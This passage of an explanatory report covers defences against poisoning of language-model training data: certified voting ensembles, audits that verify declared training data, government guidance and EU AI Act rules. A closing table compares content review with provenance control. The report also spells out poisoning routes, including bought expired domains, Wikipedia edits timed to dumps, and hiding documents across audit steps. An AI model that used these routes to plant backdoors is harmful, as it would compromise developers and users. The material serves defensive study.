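In return, extra clean data would become useful again. With twice as much text, the developer could train twice as many models of the same size and tolerate up to twice as many poisoned documents. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones in a dataset of N. If this is correct and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

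The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example can control a model. If each of the 500 models needed 250 poisoned documents, as the smallest model in the gibberish experiment did, an attacker would need about 62,500 to control half of them, and would have to get the right documents into each part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces the assumption with calculations from each model's internals, but only for attacks that change the labels on training examples.

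A developer could also assign documents to parts by source instead of by content. The guarantee would then hold up to a certain number of bad sources. An attacker with 250 documents on one domain could influence only one vote, but an attacker who left one comment on each of 250 domains could still influence up to 250. Large sites would make the parts uneven in size, and an attacker who owned several domains would count as several sources.

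### Voting on generated text

Language models are harder to protect this way because they produce long answers one token at a time, and a change in one token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a stability guarantee, that the poison can't change the answer at all, from a validity guarantee, that it can't produce a particular harmful answer. The validity guarantee is often the one that matters, and it usually takes more poison to break.

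For example, suppose 200 of 400 models vote for one answer, 190 for another and 10 for a harmful one. Six switched votes are enough to put the runner-up ahead, but the harmful answer needs 124, because it has to overtake both.

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, 100 each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On one processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, but a developer with enough processors could run the copies at the same time.

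Guarantees for longer text were much weaker. When 20 models trained on preference data voted on chatbot answers, the basic method could guarantee that one poisoned example would leave about the first six tokens unchanged. With nine poisoned examples, it could guarantee the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting worked better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the highest attack success rate for a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%.

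All 500 copies in the tool-calling experiment started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and all might vote for the attacker's answer. The guarantee therefore protects against poisoned fine-tuning data but not against the 250 documents in a pretraining corpus. Ghitu and Wicker also list backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

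### Proof of what went into a model

All these controls depend on the auditor having the real training data. A developer or employee could train on extra documents and leave them out of the record. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops several tests for such omissions. The developer hands over the data, the code and a series of copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then checks whether training on that data could have produced each copy from the one before it.

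A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, so one test checks a saved copy of the model on the text it was supposedly trained on just before the save. If the copy shows no such improvement, the developer has probably lied about the data. To stop the developer from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards, another measure requires them to hash the data and use the result to set the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing any document would then change the whole training run. With 1% of the data sampled, these tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training.

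The memorisation test can't find undeclared documents, because the auditor doesn't have them to test. To find those, the auditor has to repeat part of the training and compare the results. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out in a proposal for verifying that a developer used only a public trust's data. The auditor therefore repeats only a few stretches, preferably ones where the model changed by a suspicious amount.

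Choi and colleagues detected an addition of 5%, or about 25 million tokens, to a stretch of training that contained about 490 million. The 250 gibberish documents contained about a sixtieth as many tokens as that addition. Spread evenly over the run's 18 stretches, they would add about 0.005% to each. Choi and colleagues did not determine the smallest detectable addition, but they acknowledge that the method can't yet reveal small additions or planted backdoors. It also can't detect backdoors made with small changes to the parameters, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training.

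Small differences go undetected because they are hard to distinguish from the variation between hardware. The Gensyn team's method removes that variation, so even one undeclared document would change the result of a replayed step. The auditor still has to replay the right steps. If someone hid 250 documents in 250 different steps, replaying a random 1.2% of all steps would catch at least one with 95% probability. If all 250 were in a single step, the same check would have only a 1.2% chance of catching any, although such concentrated poison might be less effective.

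These methods protect against dishonest developers and employees, but not against a poisoned web page that the developer collected and declared in good faith.

### What governments ask for

In May 2025, American security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends using reliable sources, tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing trusted versions of a dataset. These measures work well against tampering in storage or transit, but the guidance is voluntary, and signing a dataset doesn't remove poisoned web pages already in it.

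Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. It doesn't specify which measures to use, what recall detection must reach, or how many poisoned documents a system must withstand. Brandizzi notes that the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document their data sources and quality measures, and he argues other countries should require the same.

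The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they have to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, and smaller companies can name fewer. If a corpus came from 50 million domains, the list could leave out 45 million. An attacker could put 250 documents on one of the omitted domains, or one document on each of 250, and none of those domains would appear. The list would include a large newspaper whose comment section contained poison, but an outsider couldn't learn about the poison from the newspaper's name. Such a summary can help publishers discover that a developer used their work, but an auditor looking for poison needs the source of every document.

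### Reading the text or checking the source

The table compares content review with provenance control on the main routes by which poisoned data enters a model. Content review works better when the text is odd but the source looks ordinary. Checking the source record takes less work and is more reliable when someone changed the data after collection or used a source that investigators already know.

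| Route | Content review | Provenance control | Which works better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced at an old web address | Misses images that look normal | A published hash exposes every change | Provenance control |
| Expired domain bought before a crawl | Catches gibberish, misses fluent text | Ownership history shows the sale, but most sales are harmless | Provenance control, if the record includes ownership |
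| Domains of a known network | Expensive, and quality filters may favour well-written pages | A lookup finds every page on the list for very little money | Provenance control |
| New domains on no list | Can catch odd text | Caps cost an attacker little, but tracing can find the rest after one confirmed page | Content review, followed by tracing |
| Wikipedia edit timed to a dump | Catches obvious vandalism, misses plausible claims | A minimum age for each version removes the advantage of timing | Provenance control, although some edits last |
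| Comment on someone else's page | Can catch gibberish and repeated strings, misses ordinary opinions | Trusting or capping the site doesn't help, but removing comments does | Provenance control if the software can separate comments; otherwise content review |
| Contractor or public dataset | Small datasets allow close reading, but a skilled supplier can disguise poison | Signatures show only who supplied the data; tracing finds their other deliveries | Content review, followed by tracing |
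| Agent recording altered by a malicious page | A reviewer may notice the agent following a strange instruction | The record shows the developer's own system unless it also lists the pages visited | Content review |
| Documents added by an employee after filtering | Works only if the developer filters the final dataset again | A hash deposited with an outsider exposes any addition | Provenance control |
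| Model parameters edited after release | There is no text to read | A signed hash exposes the edit | Provenance control |
| Downloaded model with a backdoor from its original training | Requires the original training data | A signature confirms the publisher but not the training | Neither, without the original data |
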